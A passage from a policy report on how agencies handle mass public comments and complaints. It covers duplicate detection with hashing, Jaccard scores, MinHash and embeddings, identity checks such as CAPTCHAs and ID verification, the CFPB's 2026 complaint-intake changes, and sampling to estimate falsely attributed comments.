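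Any change to the words produces a new code, so the software counts a form letter with "Dear Sir" added as a unique comment. *When Models Disagree* (2026), a study of how AI models analyse public comments, hashed only the first 500 characters, so later changes didn't affect the code. It found that 475 of the 1,260 comments on one docket matched one of nine campaign templates. But a comment that opened with the form letter and went on to two pages of new evidence would also have matched. Losing such a comment did little harm in the study, because the researchers were only choosing comments to test models on, but an agency that has to answer significant comments can't safely use the same method.

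### Nearly the same words

To catch edited copies, software breaks each text into overlapping sequences of words, often three at a time. "Fast boats erode the banks" contains "fast boats erode", "boats erode the" and "erode the banks". The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

It runs from 0 for texts with no sequence in common to 1 for texts with all the same sequences.

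Suppose the angling club that wants a speed limit in the estuary gives its members this letter:

> Please adopt the speed limit in the estuary. Fast boats erode the banks and frighten the fish, and anglers like me have fewer places left to go.

One member changes "frighten" to "scare". Another makes that change and also replaces "erode" with "damage". A third leaves the letter alone but adds a sentence at the end: "The map omits the seal nursery below the old pier." A fourth asks a chatbot to reword the whole thing and sends this:

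> I support a lower speed limit for boats on this water. Their wakes wash away the shoreline and drive off fish, which leaves anglers with nowhere to cast.

The club's letter has 27 words and therefore 25 three-word sequences. Changing "frighten" removes the three sequences that contained it and creates three new ones. That leaves 22 shared sequences out of 28 in total, a score of 0.79.

| Version compared with the club's letter | Sequences shared | Sequences in either | Jaccard score |
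|---|---|---|---|
| One word changed | 22 | 28 | 0.79 |
| Two words changed | 19 | 31 | 0.61 |
| Sentence about the seals added | 25 | 35 | 0.71 |
| AI paraphrase | 0 | 53 | 0 |

The paraphrase makes the same case as the original but scores zero when word sequences are compared. Comparing single words hardly helps, since the two letters share only six of their 47 distinct words, and three of those are "the", "and" and "to".

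Someone has to choose the minimum score that counts as a match. *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026), an audit of how the EPA responds to comments, used 0.7, which would group the first and third members' letters with the original. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) used 0.8 to clean a collection of Somali web pages, and at that threshold none of the four would match.

Comparing every pair takes too long on a big docket. The 44,821 comments on the digital asset rule form about a billion pairs. A technique called MinHash avoids most of the comparisons. The software uses a hash function to turn every sequence in a letter into a number, then keeps only the smallest. The smallest number across two letters is equally likely to come from any sequence in either one, and the letters' own smallest numbers match only if they share that sequence. The probability of a match therefore equals the Jaccard score. *SomaliWeb v1*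 repeats this with 64 hash functions, giving each document a signature of 64 numbers.

It then splits each signature into 16 bands of four numbers and calculates the exact Jaccard score only for pairs that agree on at least one whole band. For a pair with a score of *s*, the probability of that is

1 − (1 − s⁴)¹⁶.

The letter with one changed word would pass this filter more than 99.9% of the time, while a pair with a score of 0.1 would pass about once in 600 times. So the software skips nearly all unrelated pairs and misses very few close ones.

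The last step turns pairs into groups. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which applies the technique to text for training language models, treats any chain of matching pairs as one group. With a threshold of 0.7, the letter with two changed words doesn't match the original, but it scores 0.79 against the letter with one changed word, so it joins the group through that letter. This helps here, but a long enough chain can link letters that have little in common.

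### The same argument in different words

To recognise the paraphrase, software has to compare meanings. Kao did this on the FCC docket by turning each text into a list of numbers and grouping the lists that were close together. Such a list is called an embedding, and a language model can compute it from the whole text. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which for two lists **a** and **b** is

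cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

Identical texts score 1, and the score falls as the meanings diverge.

In 2021, the CDO Council, a body of federal agencies' chief data officers, tested a tool for grouping similar public comments and published the results in *Implementing Federal-Wide Comment Analysis Tools*. As an example, the report compares "You and I like toast" with "We like toast". The sentences share only two of their six different words but have a cosine similarity of about 0.92. After trying the tool on comments to the EPA and the Department of Agriculture, the team suggested treating pairs above 0.85 as very similar.

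The results on real comments are less reassuring than the toast example. One pair that the report presents as a success concerns a rule on food assistance. The first comment says that cutting benefits will harm families and children, and asks the agency to do the right thing. The second agrees, but adds that cuts would fall disproportionately on elderly and disabled people. An official who read only the first would miss that point. The software mostly measured whether the two comments took the same side on the same subject. The council recommends that agencies retraining the model include pairs of dissimilar comments on the same topic, presumably because the model distinguishes these least reliably.

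There is no agreed cut-off for similarity in meaning, either. *DecomposeRL* (2026), which trains a model to check factual claims, added embeddings because MinHash missed paraphrases. It removed repeated claims from its training data at a cosine similarity of 0.70, well below the council's 0.85. A low threshold is reasonable there because mistakenly removing a few distinct claims does very little harm.

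Newer systems combine the methods to save computing time. *SemHash-LLM* (Fang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses quick comparisons to rule out most pairs and runs a language model only on the uncertain ones. This makes it practical to look for paraphrases in a very large collection. Someone must still decide whether a letter about erosion and a letter about erosion near a school make the same argument.

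### What agencies do with duplicates

Four of the 2021 recommendations from the Administrative Conference of the United States deal with mass comments. In the first, the Conference asks the General Services Administration to give agencies a common de-duplication tool, which they could modify or replace. It adds that agencies' software should help staff search for the unique content of comments, as commercial legal databases do. In the second, it suggests that agencies invite campaign organisers to file one comment with many signatures instead of thousands of copies. Under the third, an agency may post a single example of identical comments, or only the parts that differ, if it explains this and bears in mind that people want to confirm that their comments arrived. Under the fourth, any total the agency reports should still include the copies, and the agency should consider letting the public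 see all of them.

Randolph May, who had filed comments in every net neutrality proceeding over 15 years, wrote in a separate statement that the form comments of 2017 often made a search for useful ones "well-nigh impossible".

According to the CDO Council, agencies used to have a shared de-duplication tool in the document system behind Regulations.gov, but the system's latest version had dropped it. Until the feature returned, agencies could ask the help desk to run de-duplication for them. Most of the agencies the council spoke to were reviewing comments by hand in Excel, Word and SharePoint, whether they had ten comments or millions.

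The EPA uses its own software to group duplicate and near-duplicate comments, and has a fixed policy for posting them. If they arrive separately, the agency posts one sample with the number received. It posts all the comments a campaign delivers in a bundle, unless they are printed form letters or postcards. Posting only a sample keeps the docket readable, but outsiders can't see the other near-duplicates to check whether the software grouped a letter that contained something new.

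The Internal Revenue Service has had less practice. Its officials gave GAO two examples of proposals that drew many comments: the digital asset rule, with 44,821, and a rule on a clean hydrogen tax credit, with 29,989. Interest groups gave their members templates for commenting on the hydrogen rule, and de-duplication handles templates well. Some commenters on the digital asset rule used AI, and officials noted that AI writes a different comment for each person even when they are all making the same point. GAO concluded that this makes duplicates harder to identify. According to the contract, the agency's litigation-support software has no AI capabilities, so it would probably miss paraphrases.

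The agency reserves the software for rules that it expects to defend in court, and even then staff sometimes read the comments by hand to avoid setting it up. Reading by hand is sensible for a rule with 25 comments but harder to justify for one with 29,989, where a few hours of setup could replace weeks of reading.

Officials said the number of comments had not substantially altered the timetable for either the digital asset rule or the hydrogen rule. That is believable for the hydrogen rule, which came out about 13 months after the proposal. But we can't tell from this how carefully anyone read the comments, and the agency has lost staff since then.

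GAO recommended that the agency write procedures for mass comments, including those written with AI. Treasury disagreed, saying its existing guidelines reflect extensive experience with mass comments and are deliberately non-prescriptive. GAO answered that the agency's manual contains no specific guidance on mass comments. The agency also has no threshold for deciding when it has received them. GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

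### New facts inside familiar letters

Grouping too loosely can hide an important comment. In the estuary example, the sentence about the seal nursery may be the only new information for the agency in 9,000 letters. The letter that contains it has a Jaccard similarity of 0.71 to the original, while the harmless copy with two words changed scores 0.61. If each letter is compared directly with the original, any threshold low enough to include the harmless copy in the group will also include the letter about the seal nursery.

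Counting character differences works better on this example. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of comments on AI policy, scores the similarity of two texts by how many characters must be inserted or deleted to turn one into the other, and treats pairs scoring above 0.90 as near-duplicates. The copy with two changed words scores about 0.94. The letter about the seals scores about 0.85, below the threshold, so a reader would see its sentence about them. But the example is unusually short. In a 300-word form letter, adding the same sentence would leave the score at about 0.98, and the letter would be treated as a near-duplicate.

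Jaccard scores have the same problem with long letters. If a form letter has *m* sequences and someone adds *n* words at the end, the score is m / (m + n). At a threshold of 0.7, a sender could add up to 127 words to a 300-word letter, enough to describe a serious flaw in a rule, and the letter would still be placed in the group. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* notes that a few letters in EPA campaigns do add scientific facts or personal experience, because the organisers suggested it.

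Attachments can cause a worse mistake. The CDO Council found that some commenters write only "see attached" in the comment box and put their evidence in a file. Software that compares only the boxes would treat these comments as duplicates, although agency staff say that comments with attachments tend to be substantive. *When Models Disagree* compared the attachments' text instead, but 13 were scanned images from which the software could extract only about 15 characters of gibberish.

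Identical letters can also differ in value because of who sent them. Nina Mendelson wrote in her statement on the ACUS recommendations that it should matter if a comment about a disability rule comes from a wheelchair user. Grouping by text hides that information unless the software keeps a list of senders and someone looks at it.

A good way to handle edited copies is to show the reader the differences. Suppose the 9,000 letters are 300 words long and one in ten has an extra sentence of ten words. Reading them all at 250 words a minute would take 180 hours. Reading the form letter once and then only the additions would take under 40 minutes, and the reader would still see the mention of the seals. Earlier tools displayed differences. The CDO Council's prototype didn't, but its report recommends adding the feature. It lets an agency group letters quite loosely without losing any of their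 content.

To build the dataset described in *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) grouped 42.3 million federal comments with MinHash and had a language model extract claims only from representative comments in each group. This was the riskier course, because a claim that appears only in another comment in the group would never enter the dataset. Such omissions are tolerable in research on broad patterns, but an agency that missed a claim this way could lose in court over it.

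### How much reading is left

Grouping too strictly is safe but saves no time. If all 9,000 anglers used a chatbot, software that compares words would produce 9,000 groups of one. Displaying the differences wouldn't help, because nearly every word would be different. Embeddings could group the letters, but somebody would then have to check that none contained a new fact, by reading them or by trusting an AI tool to list their claims. Grouping paraphrases also has weaker legal support, because ACUS's 2011 advice covers identical or nearly identical comments and a paraphrase is neither. By the IRS lawyers' standard, a paraphrase would presumably count as a unique comment that staff must consider.

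The savings vary widely across real dockets. Grouping by words and meaning left under 4% of the FCC's 22 million comments ungrouped. In *When Models Disagree*, a reader would still have had to open 794 of the 1,260 comments, including one for each template. *Who Gets Heeded?* found that 34.3% of 6,513 comments to the EPA belonged to groups of near-identical texts. It covered only comments that addressed a specific requirement in a rule, so the share among all comments was probably higher. A cut of about a third would reduce an office's load from 1.25 to roughly 0.82, so its backlog would stop growing.

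The CDO Council estimates that grouping saves about 4.5 hours for every 100 comments, based on a survey and a small trial with EPA staff. It suggests that agencies with millions of comments multiply that figure. The estimate is not much use for planning, because grouping 100 copies of one letter saves more time than grouping 100 unrelated letters.

So the third premise is false for copies and nearly false for edited copies, where a reader needs to see only the changes. It still holds for letters that say the same thing in different words. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking*, an essay from the early months of ChatGPT, predicted that AI would make mass comments look less alike and strain the tools that group them. The tax agency's experience is an early sign of this. Campaigns still send copies, and about 60% of the comments on New Mexico's Project Jupiter were the same letter. But rewording each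 letter now costs an organiser almost nothing, and firms such as CiviClick already advertise personalised messages as an advantage. De-duplication will still save the most time on campaigns that don't try to avoid it.

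## Checking who sent a submission

When software cannot group letters by their wording, an agency can look at the senders instead. An identity check is any test that the sender is human, is the person named, or has not already submitted. People often say that such checks find "authentic" submissions, but the word covers four separate properties:

- A human wrote the text.
- A human sent it.
- The person named on it sent it.
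- That person sent only one.

The student who filed 7.7 million comments on net neutrality used a sentence that a person had written, but his comments had none of the other three properties. If a retired teacher files one chatbot-written letter under her own name, the letter lacks only human authorship. The common checks test for different properties, and only AI-text detection tests for human authorship.

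| Check | Human wrote it | Human sent it | Named person sent it | Only one per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-text detection | Estimates it | No | No | No |
| CAPTCHA | No | Weakly | No | No |
| Email or phone confirmation | No | No | Weakly | Weakly |
| Address validation | No | No | No | No |
| Government ID | No | At enrolment | Yes | If the agency keeps a record |
| Proof of personhood | No | At enrolment | No | Yes |

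### Detecting AI text

Many detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model reads it and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. The text's perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)),

where *n* is the number of words. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Text generators favour likely words, so low perplexity suggests a machine. Other detectors learn the difference from large collections of human and machine writing.

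People with a limited English vocabulary also favour likely words. Liang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of these essays as machine-written, but they made almost no mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Newer detectors can be far more accurate. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that the best commercial detector they tested very rarely mistook human writing for machine writing or the reverse, even on short passages.

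Even a detector with a low error rate can wrongly flag many people on a large docket. Suppose a tenth of the 44,821 comments on the digital asset rule came from a chatbot, and a detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 4,260 chatbot comments and 400 that people wrote themselves. A sender who wants to avoid detection can run the same detector before filing and reword any comment it flags, for well under a cent. People who don't know a detector exists are the most likely to suffer from a false alarm.

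Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would save an agency little reading. Staff must consider a unique comment even if a machine wrote it, so they would still have to read it after the detector flagged it. The detector would also flag comments from residents who had a model translate their own objections.

### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA sets a task that is supposed to be easy for people and hard for software, such as reading distorted letters or picking out the squares of a photograph that contain a bus. Some versions also score the visitor's browsing history and mouse movements.

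CAPTCHAs, the tests websites use to tell people from programs, are no longer hard for software. Searles and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, had 1,400 people solve them and compared the results with those of published programs built to defeat them. On distorted text, people took 9 to 15 seconds and got between 50% and 84% right, while the programs took under a second and were almost always right. Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer built a program that solved every image challenge it was given in Google's widely used reCAPTCHA v2 (*Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, 2024).

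A sender without a program that solves CAPTCHAs can hire people to solve them for a few dollars per thousand. At $3 per thousand, solving one for each of the broadband industry's 8.5 million fake comments in 2017 would have added $25,500 to a budget of $4.2 million. CAPTCHAs still stop carelessly written scripts, but they also stop some people with poor eyesight or unsteady hands, who may find the audio alternatives no easier.

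### Email, phone and address checks

A website confirms an email address by sending it a link or a code. Entering the code shows that someone controls the mailbox, but not that the name on the comment is theirs. This check would have hindered the 2017 contractors who filed comments with stolen email addresses, because the codes would have gone to the real owners. The contractors could then have paired the stolen names with new mailboxes. The student used a disposable email service, which can also receive codes.

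Phone confirmation works the same way but costs a sender more, since phone numbers are scarcer than email accounts. Still, online services rent out numbers that can receive a single code. The agency can't tell whose phone received the code unless it compares the sender's name with the phone company's records. Phone confirmation also excludes people without a mobile phone and causes trouble for couples who share one.

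Address validation checks the address a sender gives against a list of addresses that receive mail. It catches invented addresses, like many of the student's, but not stolen ones, and anyone can copy a valid address from a public directory. It also excludes people with no fixed home and people whose new or rural homes are missing from the list. An agency could mail a code to each address, but that would take up much of a 60-day comment period.

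### Government ID and proof of personhood

A government ID check requires the sender to photograph a passport or driving licence, and often their own face, and compares the details with official records. Of the common checks, it gives the best evidence that the named person is the sender. To defeat it, an attacker needs a convincing forgery, a stolen identity that can pass the face check, or a real person willing to take part. The check excludes people without documents and deters those who don't want the government to have a copy. It also works poorly for organisations. For a trade association, the agency would have to check an employee's ID and then decide whether that employee speaks for the association.

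Proof of personhood tries to establish that each sender is a different human without learning who any of them are. Adler and colleagues (2024) set out the idea in *Personhood credentials*. An issuer, such as a government, checks once that an applicant is a real person who has not enrolled before, and the applicant's phone then stores a secret number, *k*. To comment on docket *d*, the phone sends a cryptographic proof that it holds a valid secret, without revealing which, together with a tag

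tag = F(k, d),

where F is a function that nobody can run backwards. If the same person comments twice on one docket, the two tags match and the agency can reject or merge the comments. On another docket the person has a different tag, so nobody can link the two.

Credentials can fail at enrolment if the issuer doesn't recognise someone who has already enrolled. Preventing this may require iris scans or official documents, which would exclude the same people as an ID check. After enrolment, people can lend or sell their credentials. If renting one cost $10, the industry's $4.2 million would have bought 420,000 comments instead of 8.5 million, about 95% fewer, and the student could have afforded very few.

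### The consumer complaint system

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which takes complaints about financial companies, adopted several of these checks in 2026. It forwards most complaints to the company concerned, which should answer within 15 days, or within 60 if it needs longer. CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts 6.64 million complaints in 2025, up from about 352,000 in 2019 and roughly double the 2024 total. The CFPB sent 90% of the 2025 complaints to companies, almost all within a day. Its system forwards many complaints automatically and its staff review only some by hand, so company employees do most of the reviewing.

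Nearly all the growth is in complaints about credit reports, the records of people's borrowing that lenders consult. These complaints rose from about 150,000 in 2019 to over five million in 2025, and most were against the three large credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion.

In an announcement on its website, the CFPB blames several overlapping causes. Credit repair firms, which charge people to get negative entries removed from their reports, use the complaint system as a business tool. Social media influencers urge their followers to complain, AI tools file on people's behalf, and new companies dispute accurate entries to raise customers' credit scores. In its annual report, the CFPB puts more weight on AI, which it says helps "bad actors to flood the system with duplicative and spurious submissions". The CFPB doesn't estimate in either document how many complaints AI wrote or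 sent. AI can't explain the early growth, because total complaints almost tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

The first change came on 4 February 2026, when the CFPB added a notice telling people to dispute an error with the credit bureau before complaining, and required them to attest to statements about their eligibility. The law firm Cooley thought the new text applied only to complaints about credit reports (*CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal*), while the Consumer Federation of America (2026) said it appeared before complaints of every kind. Both could be right if everyone sees the notice but it applies only to complaints about credit reports.

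The CFPB then announced identity checks on 24 June, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, a law-firm blog. Anyone who creates an online account must now confirm an email address and a mobile number, and third parties must disclose their involvement. The CFPB also plans to validate addresses and is considering a way for companies to send back complaints from users who seem to be abusing the system.

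These checks don't verify enough to solve the problem the CFPB describes. Two-factor authentication shows that someone controls a mailbox and a phone, and a credit repair firm's client controls both. The disclosure rule depends on third parties being honest. Third-party help is also not improper in itself, because the law the CFPB enforces defines a consumer to include an agent or representative acting on someone's behalf. A person who asks an AI tool to dispute an error and then enters the authentication code passes every check.

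The credit bureaus' trade association had asked for much of this. National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes* reports that the association's requests included a prominent notice, two-factor authentication and a limit on complaints per phone number. National Consumer Law Center's *Comments re changes to CFPB complaint intake form* (2026) adds that the industry wanted credit bureaus to be able to remove a complaint from the totals if they thought the consumer had not contacted them first. Companies benefit when it is harder to complain about them, whether the complaints are true or false, though this doesn't make the proposals wrong.

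### Whether the complaints were valid

Consumer groups reply that the errors are real and that the checks will suppress valid complaints. The National Consumer Law Center's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People* says the CFPB gave no evidence of widespread abuse and did not explain how it would tell abuse from legitimate concerns. Advocates and legal experts told *Money* that no law stops people from complaining to the CFPB first.

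The CFPB's own figures give the consumer groups considerable support. In 2025, companies closed 40% of credit-reporting complaints, about 2.1 million, with "non-monetary relief", which usually means they corrected or deleted something. That was up from 1.3 million in 2024, and the CFPB describes the changes as updates and deletions to inaccurate entries. In 88% of the complaints sent to companies, people said they had already tried to resolve the problem with the company, although the CFPB notes that companies' records show a different rate.

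There is also some evidence of abuse. Companies returned about 469,800 complaints of all kinds for suspected fraud and 63,200 because an unauthorised third party had sent them, together about 9% of the complaints they received. But one credit bureau made more than 90% of the fraud returns, and all the other companies combined made fewer than 47,000. Either that bureau received far more fraudulent complaints than its competitors, or it used the category much more freely. These totals exclude about 302,200 complaints that companies returned as duplicates.

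The relief rate is an imperfect measure of how many complaints were valid. The CFPB says that companies used the category inconsistently, and a company may delete an accurate entry because that is quicker than investigating it. A company may also refuse to correct a real error if it no longer fears the regulator. ProPublica found that TransUnion's relief rate, steady for several years, began to fall sharply in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October, though the number of errors on people's reports can't have halved that quickly. Experian's relief rate also fell sharply.

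Response times showed no sign of strain in 2025, when companies answered 99.6% of complaints on time even as the volume doubled. They may have hired more people or automated the work, or they may have spent less effort on each complaint, so that some were reviewed in name only. The published figures don't show which. The CFPB has also redefined its backlog to include only complaints that have waited more than 30 days, so a future fall in the backlog won't necessarily mean that people wait less.

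### Complaint volumes after the changes

The number of complaints per day didn't fall after the February notice. American Default's *CFPB Consumer Complaint Volume*, which tracks the public database, shows 541,194 complaints in January 2026 and 496,920 in February. The February total was lower only because the month was shorter, and the daily average rose slightly, from about 17,500 to 17,700. It then climbed to 19,800 in March and 21,400 in May, the highest month in the series. People determined to complain, and software acting for them, apparently clicked through the warnings. The notice may still have deterred some people with valid complaints, if an increase in complaints from others more than offset the loss.

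Those figures end before the June announcement, so they are of little use for judging two-factor authentication. The best later evidence is regional. News 12's *Complaints rise, relief falls as CFPB cuts hit tri-state consumers* (2026) analysed complaints from New York, New Jersey and Connecticut in November and found 29% more than a year earlier, while the number of people who got relief fell by 17%. That increase in complaints is smaller than the national one of about 60% in the year to May, which might mean that the checks had some effect, but the comparison is poor because it uses only three states and a different period.

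The relief figures are a better test. If identity checks mainly removed false complaints, a larger share of the remaining ones should have succeeded. Instead, the share fell by roughly a third in these three states. This is only weak evidence against that idea, because companies were also under less pressure from the regulator and much of the year came before the checks began.

Meanwhile, the CFPB's staff fell by almost 40% between January 2025 and July 2026, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*. WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026) describes a plan to cut the team that handles complaints to 40% below its size at the start of 2025. The agency was planning to shrink its review capacity while complaints doubled, whereas the overload argument is based on capacity growing slowly.

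Outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the checks work. In August, the CFPB said it would stop publishing the text of complaints, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*. Without the text, outsiders cannot repeat the kind of analysis that exposed the templates on the net neutrality docket. Bracken (2026) reported in *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database* that the CFPB also did not answer GAO's questions about how it maintains and analyses data in the changed system. The CFPB's general counsel called the matter a "non-existent issue".

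### What the official advice and a House bill would require

For federal rulemaking, the Administrative Conference of the United States recommended much lighter measures in 2021. Items 5 to 7 of its recommendations cover computer-generated comments. Where feasible, agencies should flag the ones they have identified, or store them separately, and note this in the docket. Agencies that run their own comment sites should consider a CAPTCHA or something similar, and Regulations.gov should keep its CAPTCHA. When an agency publishes a final rule, it should identify any comments it relied on that it knows were computer-generated, and say whether it removed others.

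Items 8 to 10 concern false attribution. People who find their names on comments they never sent should be able to report them, even after the deadline, and ask the agency to remove them or make them anonymous. The agency should note in the docket that it has flagged or removed a comment. If it relies on a falsely attributed comment, it should keep an anonymous version on file, which preserves any sound argument the comment makes, and say so in the final rule. These measures would have helped Sarah Reeves, whom the FCC invited to file a second comment disowning the one in her late mother's name.

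None of these items calls for agencies to verify identities. A footnote distinguishes software that checks whether a commenter is human from technology that makes commenters prove who they are. Item 6 blurs this distinction by calling reCAPTCHA an "identity proofing tool".

A bill in the House of Representatives would turn part of the advice into law. Representative Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, introduced H.R. 9643, the *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in July 2026. It would require agencies to check "to the greatest extent possible", at the moment of filing, that a human had submitted each electronic comment. They would also have to label mass comments and publish a policy on mass and computer-generated ones. The original text let agencies post a single example of a mass comment with a count of the copies. The committee chairman's *Amendment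 in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) drops that option but keeps the rest.

The bill defines a computer-generated comment as one whose substance is "primarily" the work of software. This handles mixed authorship better than the Conference's wording. It probably wouldn't cover the comment from the marina owner who gave a chatbot two objections and accepted a third. But agencies would have to adopt their policies within a year, while GAO would have two years to report on how to recognise such comments.

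The human check does not address the problem Higgins describes in the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026). He complains of identical comments from false profiles, with one man behind many of them, and that man would pass the check because he is human. The check could also disrupt honest bulk filing. Regulations.gov has an interface that lets known organisations submit many comments at once, and the bill does not specify whether one employee who uploads 9,000 members' letters counts as the human submitter of each one. The White House budget office would have to settle this in guidance due within 240 days.

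The committee approved the amended bill by 24 votes to 19 on 22 July. Legis1, which tracks congressional votes, records all the Republican votes as in favour and all the Democratic votes as against. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists no later action. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

### The case for anonymous comment

Regulations.gov lets people comment anonymously, and there are good reasons to keep it that way. A nurse who knows that her hospital ignores a safety rule may be an agency's most useful witness, but she may lose her job if her employer finds her name in the docket. An immigrant may want to comment on a detention rule but have good reason not to give the government an address. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, partly because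 authors may fear retaliation. That case did not concern rulemaking, but the same fear can keep people from commenting.

Anonymity also does less harm in rulemaking than in a vote. If a comment points out that a formula in the draft divides by the wrong number, an official can check the formula without knowing who sent the comment. And a campaign that files comments anonymously doesn't harm anyone by stealing their name.

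The argument is weaker where the agency has to trust the sender. The nurse's account of her hospital is worth more if somebody can confirm she works there, and a count of anonymous supporters is worth almost nothing. An agency could therefore accept arguments from anyone and verify only people who want it to rely on their experience or count their support. It could verify the nurse privately and publish her comment without her name, if it can keep the name secret. Proof of personhood would suit counts better, because it prevents repeats without creating a list of names that could leak.

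### Whether identity checks relieve the reviewers

The first premise of the overload argument is that producing a submission costs far less than reviewing it. Identity checks narrow that gap by raising the sender's costs, but checks that are cheap to pass don't narrow it enough. Suppose an official's time costs $60 an hour and a letter takes five minutes to read, so reviewing it costs $5. If the sender can pass the check with a phone number rented for 20 cents, reading the letter still costs 25 times as much as sending it.

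Strong checks can make it expensive to invent or borrow supporters, as the example of rented credentials showed. This matters most where officials count names. A reliable check would remove most of the doubt about the totals for Washington's tax sign-ins. It would have helped the FCC much less in 2017, because grouping the comments already removes the need to read most of the fake ones on that docket individually.

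A verified person can still send as much generated text as she likes. If someone with five accounts on her credit report had an AI agent dispute each one with all three credit bureaus every month, in new words each time, she would send 180 complaints a year. About 32,000 people like her, each with a confirmed phone and a real address, could produce as many credit-reporting complaints as the CFPB received in 2025.

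Limiting each person to one submission would stop one person from sending many, but it wouldn't stop a large campaign. If 9,000 real members of an angling club each send one letter that a chatbot has worded differently, every sender would pass an ID check, and the agency would still have 750 hours of reading at five minutes a letter. One verified sender can also attach a 300-page report that a model wrote in a few minutes, which makes a proper review take longer without increasing the number of submissions.

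Checks can also shorten the queue by driving away people with something useful to say, and reviewers can't tell from a shorter queue whether this has happened. An agency that adds a check should therefore follow up with a random sample of people who started a submission and gave up. If many had valid complaints, the agency has reduced its workload partly by turning away people the system was meant to serve.

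## Checking a sample of submissions

An agency can also draw a random sample of the submissions themselves, examine it thoroughly and infer what the rest are like.

Reviewers can check a sample of a few hundred submissions to get a good estimate of the share of all submissions with some property, such as a stolen name. But a sample is a bad way to find out whether any submission contains something that matters, such as proof that the draft rule rests on a mistake, because the submission with the proof probably won't be in the sample.

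### Estimating a share

Suppose officials draw *n* submissions at random from a total of *N* and find that a share *p* of them has the property. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √((N − n)/(N − 1)).

About 95 samples in 100 will give an estimate within this distance of the true share.

Suppose an agency samples 400 of the 20,000 emails it received and establishes that 240 of the people named, or 60%, never sent theirs. The margin of error is just under five percentage points, so about 55% to 65% of all the emails, or roughly 11,000 to 13,000, are false.

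The total number of emails hardly affects the margin, because *N* appears only in the last term, which is close to 1 unless the sample is a large part of the whole. A sample of 400 from the FCC's 22 million comments on net neutrality would have had almost the same margin. The hours of work depend on how precise an answer the agency wants (halving the margin takes a sample four times as large), so they don't grow when a campaign sends more emails.

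### The Southern California check

The South Coast air district tried a similar check on the emails CiviClick had delivered opposing its gas heater rules. According to Takemura, staff contacted 172 of the people named as senders, and five replied. Two confirmed their emails, and three said they knew nothing about them. The district rightly said it could not draw a definitive conclusion about the whole batch.

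Three denials in five replies is 60%, the same share as in the example above, but the usual formula now gives a margin of 43 points and an impossible upper limit of 103%. For samples this small, statisticians calculate the limits directly from the binomial distribution. If the true share of false emails were 14.7%, three or more denials in five replies would occur only 2.5% of the time. If it were 94.7%, three or fewer would also occur 2.5% of the time. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 15% to 95%.

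Even that is too generous, because it treats the five people who answered as a random draw from all 172 people named. If staff count the 167 who did not answer as unknown, they can be sure of only three false emails and two real ones. The true share of false emails among the 172 could then be anything from 1.7% (3/172) to 98.8% (170/172).

People who reply may also differ from people who don't, which statisticians call non-response bias. Someone who discovers that a stranger has used her name may be angry enough to answer at once, while a real sender sees no reason to bother. Or the real sender may recognise the subject and reply, while the other person deletes a message that makes no sense to her. If a share *f* of the emails is false, and people reply at rate *a* when theirs is false and at rate *b* when it is real, the expected share of denials among the replies is

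fa / (fa + (1 − f)b).

If 20% of the emails were false and victims were six times as likely to reply as real senders, 60% of the replies would come from victims. The share would also be 60% if 90% of the emails were false and real senders were six times as likely to reply. Collecting more replies in the same way would not distinguish these cases. If the district had contacted all 20,000 people and the same 3% had replied, it would have had about 580 replies and a margin of error of four points, but the estimate could still have been badly wrong.

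It is also unclear how staff chose the 172. Planning Magazine reports that the district first examined language patterns and metadata, then contacted "a small subset" of the senders. If staff picked the emails that looked most suspicious, the denials would overstate the problem in the whole batch.

The district's cybersecurity team asked people whether they had submitted a comment or had authorised someone else to send one for them, according to the Los Angeles Times investigation that GovTech reprinted. This was a good question because it also covered supporters who had let the campaign write their letters. But an unexpected message from a government cybersecurity team can look like a scam, which may be why some people didn't reply.

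### A design that would have worked

GAO's survey of commenters at ten federal agencies is a better model. In June 2019, GAO (2019) announced that it was emailing more than 10,000 people whose addresses appeared on a random selection of comments. It asked only two questions, and it publicised the survey so that people would know the email was real. The margin of error for each agency was nine percentage points or less. GAO estimated that 48% to 87% of commenters, depending on the agency, confirmed that they had submitted their comments. At the agency with the 48% figure, at most 30% denied it, so at least a fifth did neither. Many may have forgotten, since some of the comments were six years old. An agency that asks within weeks should get clearer answers.

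The survey could reach only people who had given an email address, so its results don't cover comments submitted without one, which were the majority at eight of the ten agencies. Surveyors treat this gap as a separate source of error, which a margin of error doesn't include. GAO's *Conducting Questionnaire Surveys*, a guide for its own staff, distinguishes errors of coverage, non-response and measurement from sampling error, the chance variation that a margin of error measures.

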